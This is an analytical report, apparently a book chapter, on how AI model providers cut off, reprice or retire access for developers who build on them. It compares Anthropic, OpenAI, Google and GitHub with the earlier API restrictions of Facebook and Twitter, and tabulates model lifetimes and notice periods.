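Thirty days of usage like c't's would cost about $3,290 at API prices, sixteen times the price of the most expensive subscription at the time. Anthropic's loss would be smaller, because it spends only about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. If that average applied here, c't's workload would cost about $490 a month to serve, and the analyst's between $110 and $225. On a $200 plan, Anthropic would lose money on the heaviest users and roughly break even on others, and lighter users would cover the difference.

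On 3 April 2026 Anthropic told subscribers that their plans would stop covering outside tools, starting with OpenClaw, at noon Pacific time the next day. firloop's *Tell HN* reproduces the email, in which Anthropic blamed the "outsized strain" that these tools put on its systems. Users could still sign in to the tools with a Claude account but would pay by the token. Anthropic offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30 percent on prepaid use, and refunds. Steinberger and a fellow investor had tried to change Anthropic's mind and, by their account, won only a week's delay.

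Programmers who discussed the email disagreed about what a subscriber had bought. One argued that Anthropic already capped use every five hours and every week, so it could manage capacity by lowering the caps for everyone, and pointed out that Claude Code could also run unattended. Another replied that the caps leave room for bursts, and that the price is set on the assumption that most people use only a small part of their allowance. An agent that works through the night breaks that assumption. Briefly's *Anthropic closes door on subscription use of OpenClaw* quotes a more technical reason from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who said Anthropic had optimised its systems for one kind of workload. Cherny had also submitted code to OpenClaw to improve its caching.

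Anthropic then changed its plans several times. In May it announced that outside tools could use subscriptions again from 15 June, but only through a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200. The maker of the code editor Zed warned its users that the change would also cover tools that run Claude Code itself. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering new business customers two free months of Codex, its rival coding agent. On 15 June Anthropic put the plan on hold, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), and tools built on its own agent software kept drawing on subscribers' normal limits. Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, found in July that a coding agent that signed in by itself with a Claude account was still billed by the token.

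In October Anthropic added monthly API credits to its more expensive plans. Individuals on its Max plans get $100 or $200 a month and teams get up to $500, according to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. Subscribers can spend the credits in any outside tool that accepts an API key. The $20 Pro plan gets none, although the May proposal would have given it $20. Anthropic's terms still forbid outside developers from offering a Claude login in their products without its agreement, and let it enforce the rule without notice.

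There is good evidence that the shortage was real. In *The Pulse*, Gergely quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen something closer to eightyfold. That same week Anthropic rented a data centre from SpaceX with more than 220,000 chips, doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and raised API limits for its Opus models. If Anthropic had invented the shortage to get more money from its customers, it would have had little reason to relax the limits so quickly.

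The April charge recovered a real cost, but a shortage does not explain why Anthropic treated outside tools differently from its own. If the problem was badly cached requests, the company could have charged for them directly, whichever program sent them. Claude Code users could still run long automated jobs under a flat plan, so the rule gave them a reason to stay with Anthropic's product. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features before locking it out.

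Even Claude Code's users did not have stable terms. In late August Anthropic announced a permanent 25 percent increase in weekly limits from 14 September, but this replaced a temporary 50 percent increase, so limits fell by 17 percent. Reece (2026) had to read the notice several times to see that it was bad news. Max subscribers have sued Anthropic, alleging that it misled them about what they were buying, according to ClawBeat's *A new class action lawsuit questions whether Anthropic broke the law* (2026).

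A model provider must also recover more than its serving costs. It may need to charge far more than the cost of answering a request to pay for its next model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts roughly $800 billion in Anthropic's commitments to future computing. Kahn points out that those commitments will squeeze Anthropic's margins if demand slows. Customers who cannot easily leave would then be the obvious people to charge more.

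### Copilot and Cursor

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant owned by Microsoft, runs on models from several companies and resells them at a fixed monthly price. Higher model prices or heavier use by customers can therefore reduce its margin. GitHub (2026) announced on 27 April that on 1 June it would replace its allowance of "premium requests" with credits. Under the old system, a quick question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost the user the same, and GitHub had absorbed much of the extra cost of long sessions.

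The plans kept their prices, from $10 to $39 a month, and each now includes credits equal to its monthly price. Copilot deducts the cost of tokens from these credits at the API rates listed for each model. Simple code completions remain unlimited, but users who run out of credits can no longer continue on a cheaper model for free. Business customers got extra credits for three months, and subscribers could preview their bills in May.

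This charge follows use closely, and GitHub applies it to every Copilot tool that consumes large numbers of tokens. A customer's $10 buys $10 of tokens at list price, so GitHub earns a margin on them only if it pays less than list price. The model's developer sets that price, which can be several times the cost of running the model, so Copilot's users may be paying for the developer's profit as well as GitHub's costs.

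GitHub treated annual subscribers less generously. They could keep the old system until their plan ran out, but from 1 June GitHub counted each use of many models as more requests. Because they had already paid for the year, they could not respond by refusing to renew. They could switch to a monthly plan and receive credit for the unused months.

Cursor had made a similar change a year earlier. In June 2025 it replaced the 500 fast requests a month on its $20 plan with $20 of model use at API prices. Many customers learned of the change from their bills. Cursor's developer, Anysphere, apologised on 4 July and offered refunds for the unexpected charges.

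## When the builder competes with the provider or is bought by a rival

A provider that sees a builder as a competitor may prefer to lose the sale, whereas one that raises its price still wants the builder's money.

### Facebook's rule against copies

Facebook wrote this preference into its rules. In July 2011, weeks after Google launched a rival social network, Facebook barred apps from linking to or promoting competing social platforms. On 25 January 2013 it added that, without Facebook's permission, developers could not use the platform to promote, or send user data to, a service that "replicates a core Facebook product or service". Most of what outsiders know about how Facebook applied these rules comes from the antitrust complaint that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed in 2020 and expanded in 2021, and from internal emails that a British parliamentary committee published in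 2018.

The rules mattered most for a feature called Find Friends. When a new user signed in to an app with a Facebook account, the app requested that person's list of friends from Facebook's API and showed which of them already used the app. Without this list, a social app looks empty to a newcomer, who has to find friends some other way or leave.

Vine, Twitter's app for six-second videos, launched on 24 January 2013 with a feature that let users find their Facebook friends. The same day Justin Osofsky, a Facebook executive, proposed by email to shut off Vine's access to friend lists unless anyone objected. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, replied, "Yup, go for it." The next day Facebook published the rule against copying its core functions. It had already cut off Voxer, a voice-messaging app, and in March it cut off MessageMe, another messaging app, within days of its launch. The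 FTC also listed Path, a social network for close friends, and Circle, a local one, among the apps Facebook cut off.

Facebook's stated reason was reciprocity. Osofsky told developers that the change affected a small number of apps that copied Facebook's functions, or used Facebook to grow without making it easy for people to share anything back. Zuckerberg had made a similar argument to colleagues two months earlier, writing that an outside app might be good for the world but not for Facebook unless its content came back. A provider can reasonably ask for something in return for valuable data. But in Vine's case, the executives discussed a competitor's new product and closed its access within hours, and their published exchange does not mention sharing back, privacy or spam.

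Path's case is less clear. Facebook cut off Path's access to friend lists in spring 2013, just after users had accused Path of texting everyone in their phone books. Path was also a competitor, and no public evidence shows whether Facebook acted because of the spam or the competition.

It is also hard to say how much the cutoffs hurt. Vine became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that April without Facebook's friend lists. Instagram, which Facebook owned, added video in June, and Twitter announced in 2016 that it would close Vine. Vine could draw on Twitter's network, so a start-up without such a parent probably suffered more. Facebook dropped the rule in December 2018, just before the British committee published the emails. A federal judge held in 2021 that merely having such a rule was lawful.

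### Twitter's limits on client apps

Independent developers wrote the early Twitter clients, which are apps for reading and posting tweets. Twitter bought one of them, Tweetie, in 2010 and turned it into its official iPhone app. In March 2011, Twitter told developers to stop building clients that reproduced the mainstream Twitter experience.

In August 2012 Twitter turned that advice into a limit. Each account that signed in to an app used one token, and Twitter announced that new clients would need its permission to exceed 100,000 tokens. Existing clients already above that number could grow to twice their size at the time. Twitter named the popular clients Tweetbot and Echofon as examples of apps it did not want more of.

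The cap limited how many copies of a client a developer could sell. A client sold once for $3 could earn at most $300,000 before the app store's 30 percent cut, and less if some buyers signed in with two accounts. Some developers responded by charging more. Tapbots, the developer of Tweetbot, charged $20 for its Mac version that October and blamed the token limit. Falcon Pro, an Android client, reached 100,000 tokens in early 2013, and its developer raised the price to more than $130 to keep new buyers away.

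Twitter said it wanted users to have a consistent experience. It also sold ads that appeared only in its own apps, so it could not show them to people using independent clients such as Tweetbot. The cap on how many people could use each client fits the advertising motive better, because Twitter also published detailed rules for displaying tweets, which could have made clients consistent without a cap.

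Twitter's next restriction came in August 2018, when it closed the data streams that clients used to refresh automatically and send notifications. The replacement cost $2,899 a month for 250 accounts, or about $11.60 per account each month, while many clients sold for a one-time payment of a few dollars. The clients kept working but became worse than the official app.

Twitter seemed to drop its opposition to competing apps in November 2021, when it removed the terms that discouraged developers from replicating its core features. Tweetbot, Twitterrific and other third-party clients stopped working without warning on 12 January 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter. Five days later Twitter wrote that it was "enforcing its long-standing API rules" but did not say which ones. On 19 January it added a clause to its developer agreement that banned substitutes for its own apps.

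The order of events counts against Twitter's explanation. It had withdrawn the closest thing to such a rule fourteen months before the cutoff, and it adopted an explicit ban a week after. Musk's Twitter was short of advertising revenue and had an obvious reason to move users to its own app, but nobody has published internal emails like those about Vine. The developers of Tweetbot and Twitterrific had sold annual subscriptions and faced refunds for the unused months, so they asked customers to decline the refunds. Tapbots put its effort into Ivory, a similar app for the network Mastodon. A client developer can reuse its code and skill this way, but its users must also be willing to change networks.

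### Meerkat

Meerkat let people broadcast live video from their phones to their Twitter followers. It launched at the end of February 2015 and spread quickly among technology journalists. When someone joined, Meerkat used Twitter's API to connect them automatically to the people they followed on Twitter, and it alerted their followers when they went live.

On 13 March, as the South by Southwest festival opened in Texas, Twitter cut off Meerkat's access to this network of followers. Meerkat's founder, Ben Rubin, said he had two hours' notice. Users could still sign in with Twitter and post links to their broadcasts. Twitter said it was limiting access in line with internal policy. The same day it confirmed that it had bought Periscope, a live-video app that had not yet launched.

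Twitter agreed to buy Periscope before Meerkat appeared, so the purchase was not a response to Meerkat. But Twitter very probably cut off Meerkat because it owned Periscope, since it did not complain about how Meerkat had behaved. An internal policy that outsiders cannot read also does little to tell developers in advance what is allowed.

Meerkat still raised more than $10 million that month. A year later, Rubin told investors that live broadcasting had not grown as hoped and that Twitter and Facebook had drawn users away through their distribution advantages. Meerkat's team moved to Houseparty, a group video app. Twitter closed Periscope in 2021, so Meerkat might have failed even with full access.

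### What a provider gives up when it refuses a rival

Facebook and Twitter gave friend lists away, so they lost no sales by withholding them. A model provider does lose sales. Let m be its monthly profit on the tokens that one of the builder's customers uses, and M its profit on a customer of its own competing app. If a share d of the builder's customers move to that app after a cutoff, refusing to supply the builder pays when

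d × M > m.

Suppose m is $10 and M is $30. The cutoff is profitable only if more than a third of the customers move to the provider's product. For each customer the builder had, the provider loses $10 and gains $15 if half of them move, or $3 if a tenth do. Customers who keep buying the provider's tokens with their own API keys reduce the $10 loss.

The share of customers who move depends on how much better the provider's model is than the others the builder offers. If a code editor offers several good models, many customers will switch to another one and keep using the editor. Facebook's m was close to zero, so even a small threat from Vine could justify closing its access.

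This formula leaves out the provider's possible loss from distillation, in which a rival buys a model's output and trains its own model on it. Distillation can copy part of the model's ability without access to its weights. If the provider expects to lose h per customer this way, the condition becomes d × M + h > m. A cutoff that looks unprofitable as a way to win customers may still make sense as a way to keep output from a competitor. Outsiders can estimate M from price lists, but they can rarely observe h.

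### Windsurf

Windsurf, a code editor, offered models from several companies and recommended Claude. In early May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3.x models, according to *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025). Windsurf published the statement before Cognition, another AI coding company, bought Windsurf.

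Windsurf could still get some Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, but not enough. It removed direct access to the Claude 3.x models for free and trial users and let them connect their own Anthropic keys instead. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 was already available only to users with their own keys. Windsurf also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage users to switch. It said it had always been willing to pay for the Claude capacity.

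Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave two reasons that week for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). The main one was OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf. Kaplan said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The other was limited computing capacity, which Anthropic was expanding with Amazon's help.

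Anthropic therefore admitted the competitive motive, and later events support it. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and Cognition announced on 14 July that it would buy the rest. On 16 July all of Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Sonnet 4. The change of buyer seems to explain this timing better than chip supply does, since Anthropic's new chips did not all arrive that week. The shortage may still have played a part, because a company short of chips has to turn some customers away and will probably start with a competitor.

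The fear that OpenAI would learn from Claude's output explains the cutoff less well. Claude's answers still reached Windsurf's software through users with their own keys, though in smaller quantities. Claude Code also competed with Windsurf regardless of who owned it, so if Anthropic had mainly wanted to remove a competing editor, it would have had little reason to restore access six weeks later.

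The episode hurt Windsurf before any sale took place. A builder can lose its supplier because of a press report about a deal that never closes, and it cannot easily deny the report while negotiating.

### OpenAI and xAI as customers

In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude. Wired reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools through the API to compare it with OpenAI's models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, in breach of Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluation.

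The two accounts are compatible. The same API call can measure a rival's coding ability and show a developer what its own model needs to match. Only logs of OpenAI's requests could show which use was more common, and neither company has published them. Anthropic's exception for safety testing suggests that it objected to product development, but Anthropic decides which requests count as safety testing and which as product development.

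In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI's engineers from using Claude inside Cursor, a third-party product. An xAI co-founder told staff that the models had stopped responding and that the team would lose some productivity but speed up work on its own coding models, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026). Anthropic's terms covered the case because xAI was building a competing model. The cutoff gave xAI another reason to develop a substitute for Claude.

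Anthropic's rule is broad, like Facebook's. State of AI points out that OpenAI and Google mainly restrict the use of their output to train competing models, whereas Anthropic's terms also cover competing products. Almost any coding tool built on Claude competes with Claude Code to some degree. Anthropic still provides Claude to many of these tools, so their builders depend on Anthropic choosing not to enforce the rule.

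### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor's developer, Anysphere, had bought models from OpenAI for nearly four years when it began to move towards a competitor. In April 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, announced that it could either buy Anysphere for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their joint work (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion*, 2026). SpaceX agreed to the purchase in June and completed it on 14 August. By then Cursor was offering Grok 4.5, a coding model it had released with SpaceX's AI unit in July.

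On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end the supply contract and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published by OpenAI, explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of control. A change-of-control clause lets one party leave when someone buys the other. Suppliers want this right because they chose to trust a particular customer and cannot choose its future owner.

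OpenAI said it was giving 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. The proposed date fell exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed the purchase. That would fit a contract that lets OpenAI leave within 90 days of a change of control, in which case OpenAI waited two weeks before telling Cursor. Neither company has published the clause. If the right to cancel did expire, OpenAI had a reason to give notice even if it hoped to negotiate, because it would have lost the right by waiting.

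OpenAI also decided, with immediate effect, not to supply Cursor with any future models, including Astra, its next one. Cursor could keep selling the models it had during the notice period, but its selection would fall behind its competitors'. A notice period that covers only existing models gives limited protection to a product whose customers want the newest one.

#### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because of its experience with "Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". It said that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that earlier in 2026 Musk admitted under oath that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, in violation of OpenAI's terms.

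In the Twitter dispute, Twitter appears to have cut off OpenAI, not the other way around. OpenAI had licensed Twitter's data, and in December 2022 Musk announced that he had paused its access. That is some evidence about whether Musk's companies honour contracts, but little evidence about whether Cursor would misuse a model.

The admission about xAI is much stronger evidence. SpaceX now owned both a company that had trained on OpenAI's output and an editor that produced a great deal of it. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC, explains why this output would be valuable. Programmers using Cursor ask models to write, debug and review code and to carry out long tasks with other software, and the replies could serve as training data for Grok. OpenAI acted on what the new owner might do, though nobody had accused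 Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

OpenAI also gave a safety reason. It said it normally uses custom contracts with large partners to make sure their products provide for "safety at scale", and that more capable models made it more accountable for how customers used them. State of AI notes that on 7 August OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. A provider of such a model has good reason to check who is reselling it and what controls they use.

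OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withdraw its models from Cursor. Its Codex agent competes with Cursor, so developers who wanted OpenAI's models would have a stronger reason to use Codex. IDC thinks this helps explain why OpenAI would give up the revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also been fighting Musk in court, where a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI earlier that year.

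OpenAI planned to let developers keep using its models in Cursor with their own API keys, at standard prices, so they would still have seen its answers inside SpaceX's software. If OpenAI had feared only that the answers might reach Grok's trainers, it would have had reason to close this route too. One explanation, suggested by IDC, is that a direct contract with each developer makes it easier to trace misuse and enforce the terms. Requiring each developer to open a separate account would also reduce the volume of output. The arrangement would also have kept some of OpenAI's token sales, as a company worried about revenue would want.

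#### How much Cursor stood to lose

Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said OpenAI's models handled about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic. He had a reason to make the loss sound small, and traffic is an imperfect measure because a customer who uses OpenAI's models only once a week, for the hardest problems, may still care about them a great deal. But if the estimate is roughly right, few customers would have left Cursor for Codex to keep using OpenAI's models. In the formula above, d would have been small, which makes it less likely that OpenAI acted mainly to win Cursor's existing users. It could still have hoped to win them later with Astra.

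Latent Space's *OpenAI shuts off Cursor* (2026) argues that cutting off Cursor would have been a "nonstarter" for OpenAI in 2025 because Claude led so clearly in coding. By August 2026 OpenAI's models were a serious alternative to Claude, and Grok had become good enough at coding to make SpaceX a real competitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) adds that Cursor now belonged to a company with its own frontier model and had less to lose than in June.

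Truell also complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business" (Gear Live, 2026). The contract let OpenAI leave if Cursor changed hands, so OpenAI had never promised that kind of neutrality. Cursor's customers had more reason to be surprised, because they had no part in the contract or the sale.

Musk answered OpenAI's notice with "I couldn't care less". Truell said Cursor was talking to OpenAI to resolve the dispute, Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

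#### Why Anthropic stayed

Within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor. Anthropic could have made OpenAI's argument more forcefully, because its terms were broader, it had blocked xAI's engineers eight months earlier, and it had cut off Windsurf over a purchase that had only been reported.

Brown said that Cursor had been a reliable partner since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. State of AI offers two commercial reasons for Anthropic not to cut Cursor off. Claude was the most heavily used family of models in Cursor, so a cutoff would have sent a lot of business to competitors. Anthropic was also renting chips from SpaceX, including the data centre it had taken on in May when it was short of capacity. IDC, too, considers the chips a plausible reason. Anthropic has confirmed neither explanation, and both give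 it reason to keep supplying Cursor for now. If it found enough chips elsewhere, it would no longer depend on SpaceX for them, but a cutoff would still risk losing Cursor's customers.

The comparison with Windsurf shows that a provider does not automatically cut off a builder bought by a competitor, even when the provider has a written rule against competing products. The provider weighs what it would lose, so a builder with a large customer base, or one whose owner supplies something the provider needs, is much safer than a start-up with neither. The neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan propose would reduce the provider's discretion.

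#### What happened on 12 November

OpenAI extended Cursor's access past the planned 12 November cutoff while the companies kept negotiating, and on 2 December they announced a new agreement. SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build that week. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the editor offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra models that OpenAI had planned to withhold.

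OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections for how SpaceX could use OpenAI's models and their output, and that technical progress by both teams had made it possible. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

The outcome partly supports OpenAI's account. If OpenAI had only wanted to keep a competitor's editor from selling its best models, it would not have agreed three months later to supply Astra to the same editor under the same owner. The new agreement fits well with a fear of distillation, which better contract terms and monitoring might reduce.

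The case also fits hold-up, because the purchase gave OpenAI a brief right to cancel, which it used to reopen a contract it had signed when Cursor was independent. SpaceX may have accepted stricter limits on output, a higher price or both. Without the old and new contracts, outsiders cannot tell how much of the change protects OpenAI's models and how much increases its share of the profit. For three months, Cursor's developers did not know whether they would keep the models they used, though they lost none of them.

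## When a model or interface is retired or quietly changed

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor affected one customer, but a retirement, the scheduled end of a model or API version, cuts off everyone, including builders who pay on time and don't compete with the provider. Builders usually get notice, but they need enough of it to find a substitute, rewrite their software and test the result.

### Facebook's change to friends' data

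A versioned API lets a provider run old and new rules side by side. Each request specifies a version, and the provider announces a date after which it will stop answering requests for the old version. Builders can change their code at any time before then.

Facebook introduced API versions in April 2014 and used them to reduce the data that apps could read. Under version 1.0, an app could read a user's profile and, with that user's permission, friends' birthdays, workplaces, likes and photos, even if the friends had never installed the app. Version 2.0 showed an app only those friends who also used the app. New apps had to use version 2.0 immediately, while existing apps had until 30 April 2015. Facebook later told the US Congress that it had given 61 companies up to six more months.

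Facebook said it acted because users objected to outsiders getting their data without their knowledge. The users had good reason to object. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz that collected data on up to 87 million people, and that data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

Dozens of startups that had used Facebook's data closed, sold themselves or overhauled their businesses, according to Benton's *Facebook’s Restrictions on User Data Cast a Long Shadow*, a 2015 news summary. It gives no separate count of closures. One of these startups, Six4Three, had spent $250,000 on an app that searched friends' photos for people in swimwear. Its lawsuit against Facebook brought the internal emails about Vine to light. The app also shows why a provider might want to close such access, since the people in the photos had not agreed to the search.

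A year's notice was enough for apps that used friend data as an extra, but not for apps that needed it, because nobody else sold the data. OpenAI's video customers had a similar problem in 2026, when OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave them six months' notice that the Sora 2 model and its API would end on 24 September and listed no replacement.

### Why a model is harder to replace

Developers who left version 1.0 of Facebook's API knew which data they would lose. A program that requested a friend's birthday would fail the same way every time, and a developer who had fixed each failure had finished the migration.

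When a provider replaces a model, the format of the request can stay the same while the answers change. Suppose the old model in the lease app tended to give tenants overconfident advice, so the developer added an instruction to be cautious. A newer model might follow that instruction so strictly that it stops answering simple questions about rent. The app's safeguards may also stop working, because a filter that searches for phrases the old model used in bad answers will miss the same mistake in different words. The provider cannot list these problems in advance because it does not know which of the old model's behaviors the app relies on.

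Some changes cause errors. Many builders set a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random, so that similar questions would get similar answers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects requests that include this setting, and advises builders to guide the model through instructions instead. Google deprecated the same setting in July.

Builders lose more when a model is retired if they have fine-tuned it, or trained it further on their own examples. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from. It is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. Eight days later, OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1. Builders with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will then lose it and be unable to use the self-serve service to train a replacement.

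OpenAI also scheduled the closure of its Evals platform, which builders could have used to compare old and new models. The platform was set to close on 30 November 2026, eleven days before the shutdown of GPT-5 and o3, and OpenAI directed customers to another testing tool, Promptfoo.

### Fixed versions and moving names

A builder can request a model by a dated name or by an alias. The dated name "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" refers to one version of GPT-4o. An alias points to whichever version the provider chooses. Google moved "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. OpenAI regularly updates the model behind "chat-latest", an alias listed in its *Changelog*.

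An alias suits a builder with no time for maintenance, because the app gets newer models and never reaches a shutdown date. But the app's behaviour can change even when the builder has changed nothing. A dated version avoids this until the provider retires it, when the builder has to deal with all the accumulated changes at once.

Google has blurred this distinction by redirecting requests for retired models to newer ones, so developers who chose a numbered model got a different one under the same name. On 9 March 2026, it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, eleven days after announcing the date, and redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 8 October, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

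Users of Gemini 2.5 Pro had particular reason to feel misled. On 18 September Google restricted the 2.5 models to existing users but said they were "not deprecated" and would be served until further notice. It deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November. From 1 December it sent requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, from its faster Flash range, and billed them at that model's rates, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements.

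Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that rerouting calls to a newer model is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown produces an obvious error on the first day. A rerouted app keeps receiving answers, but from a model its developer may never have tested and at a different price. Requests that use a removed setting still fail. Phone apps are especially exposed because installed copies keep requesting the old model until users update them.

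That argument is persuasive for an app that gives legal or medical answers, where an unnoticed mistake can do more harm than an outage. For an app that suggests recipe titles, rerouting is probably better than an error message. Google Cloud, which sells the same models to businesses, typically returns an error for a retired model, so Google could also let its developer API customers choose between the two.

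### How much notice builders get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. It may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice, and it reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal compliance. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Google lists the earliest possible shutdown dates on its deprecations page and promises "advance notice" without saying how much, according to a passage quoted in a Hacker News exchange with mijoharas.

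The table shows how long nine recent, generally available models lasted, or will have lasted, from release to the date the provider shut them down or rerouted their traffic. The notice column counts the days from the provider's announcement to that date.

| Model | Released | Ended or due to end | Lifetime in days | Notice in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 891 | 92 |
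| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 | 640 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 491 | 183 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 365 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 427 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 481 | 103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 532 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 56 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 63 | 14 |

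OpenAI gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 half the notice its policy promises for generally available models. Neither resembles the chat, coding and research variants that OpenAI lists as examples of models that get three months' notice, and OpenAI doesn't explain the shorter period on its retirement page. A published minimum therefore protects builders less than it appears to, unless they have it in a contract.

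Anthropic has kept its promise but now gives much less notice than it used to. Users of Claude 2 had 181 days' notice in 2025, while users of Opus 4.5 got exactly 60 in November 2026. Anthropic also publishes an earliest expected retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. A developer who adopts a model on its release day can therefore plan for about a year of use, but one who adopts it ten months later may have only 60 days.

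Google's two shortest-lived models were closely related to their replacements, and Gemini 4 Argon has the same request format and token prices as its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. These changes look more like updates than retirements. But Google warned that Carbon can use more tokens on complex tasks, which raises the bill and slows the answer. Google had also advertised an introductory price for Gemini 3.7 Flash that would last until the end of December, but it stopped serving the model nearly three months before then.

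Developers who buy access to Claude through a cloud company may face different retirement dates, because Amazon, which sells Claude through Bedrock, and Google set their own schedules. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its API but tells cloud customers to check the dates themselves.

#### What a retirement does to hold-up

A retirement forces a builder to do some of the work of switching even if it stays with the same provider. This weakens the provider's power to raise prices. In the earlier worked example, a rival model cost 20 and switching cost the integrated builder 50, so the provider could charge up to 70. Suppose the provider now retires its model, and moving to the successor costs the builder 35. The builder will stay only if the new fee plus 35 is no more than the rival's price plus 50:

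fee + 35 ≤ 20 + 50, so fee ≤ 35.

The provider can now charge at most 35 instead of 70, but the builder still loses 30 because it also pays 35 for the rework. The 35 that the provider used to collect now pays for rewriting and testing that add nothing to the product.

A provider therefore has a financial reason to make it easy to move to the successor, and OpenAI offers a tool in Codex that rewrites a project for the recommended replacement. A retirement notice is probably also a good time for a builder to test a rival's model, since the builder has to rerun its tests anyway.

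Providers retire old models despite the drawbacks because those models occupy chips. Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new releases, and Google gave a similar reason when it restricted its 2.5 models. A model with few remaining users can still need machines set aside for it, so each request is expensive to serve.

### The Assistants API and GPT-4o

The end of OpenAI's Assistants API closely resembled Facebook's version change. The API kept conversations, files and instructions on OpenAI's servers, so developers did not have to store them. In March 2025 OpenAI released a replacement, the Responses API, and said it would close the older one in 2026. That August it set the date at 26 August 2026, a year away. Developers knew which functions they had to rebuild and could use the Responses API as a substitute, but those who had kept customers' conversations in the old system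 also had to move them.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in stages. It removed the model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back after complaints. OpenAI (2026) explains that some paying users wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and preferred GPT-4o's style of conversation. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o again on 13 February, 15 days later. Business customers could keep using it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks.

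By then only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users, which is probably low, because OpenAI had reported 800 million weekly users the previous October. Some of the remaining users were strongly attached to GPT-4o and complained that GPT-5.2 did not suit them in the same way. Part of the change they disliked was a deliberate safety improvement, because OpenAI had added safeguards to GPT-5.2 that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

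Companies that had built GPT-4o into their software through the API could keep it up to eleven months longer than ChatGPT users. OpenAI closed the API alias that followed ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o on 17 February, after three months' notice. It scheduled the first dated version to end on 23 October, along with older GPT-4 and o1 models, and Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that those shutdowns took effect. The last two dated versions will end in January 2027.

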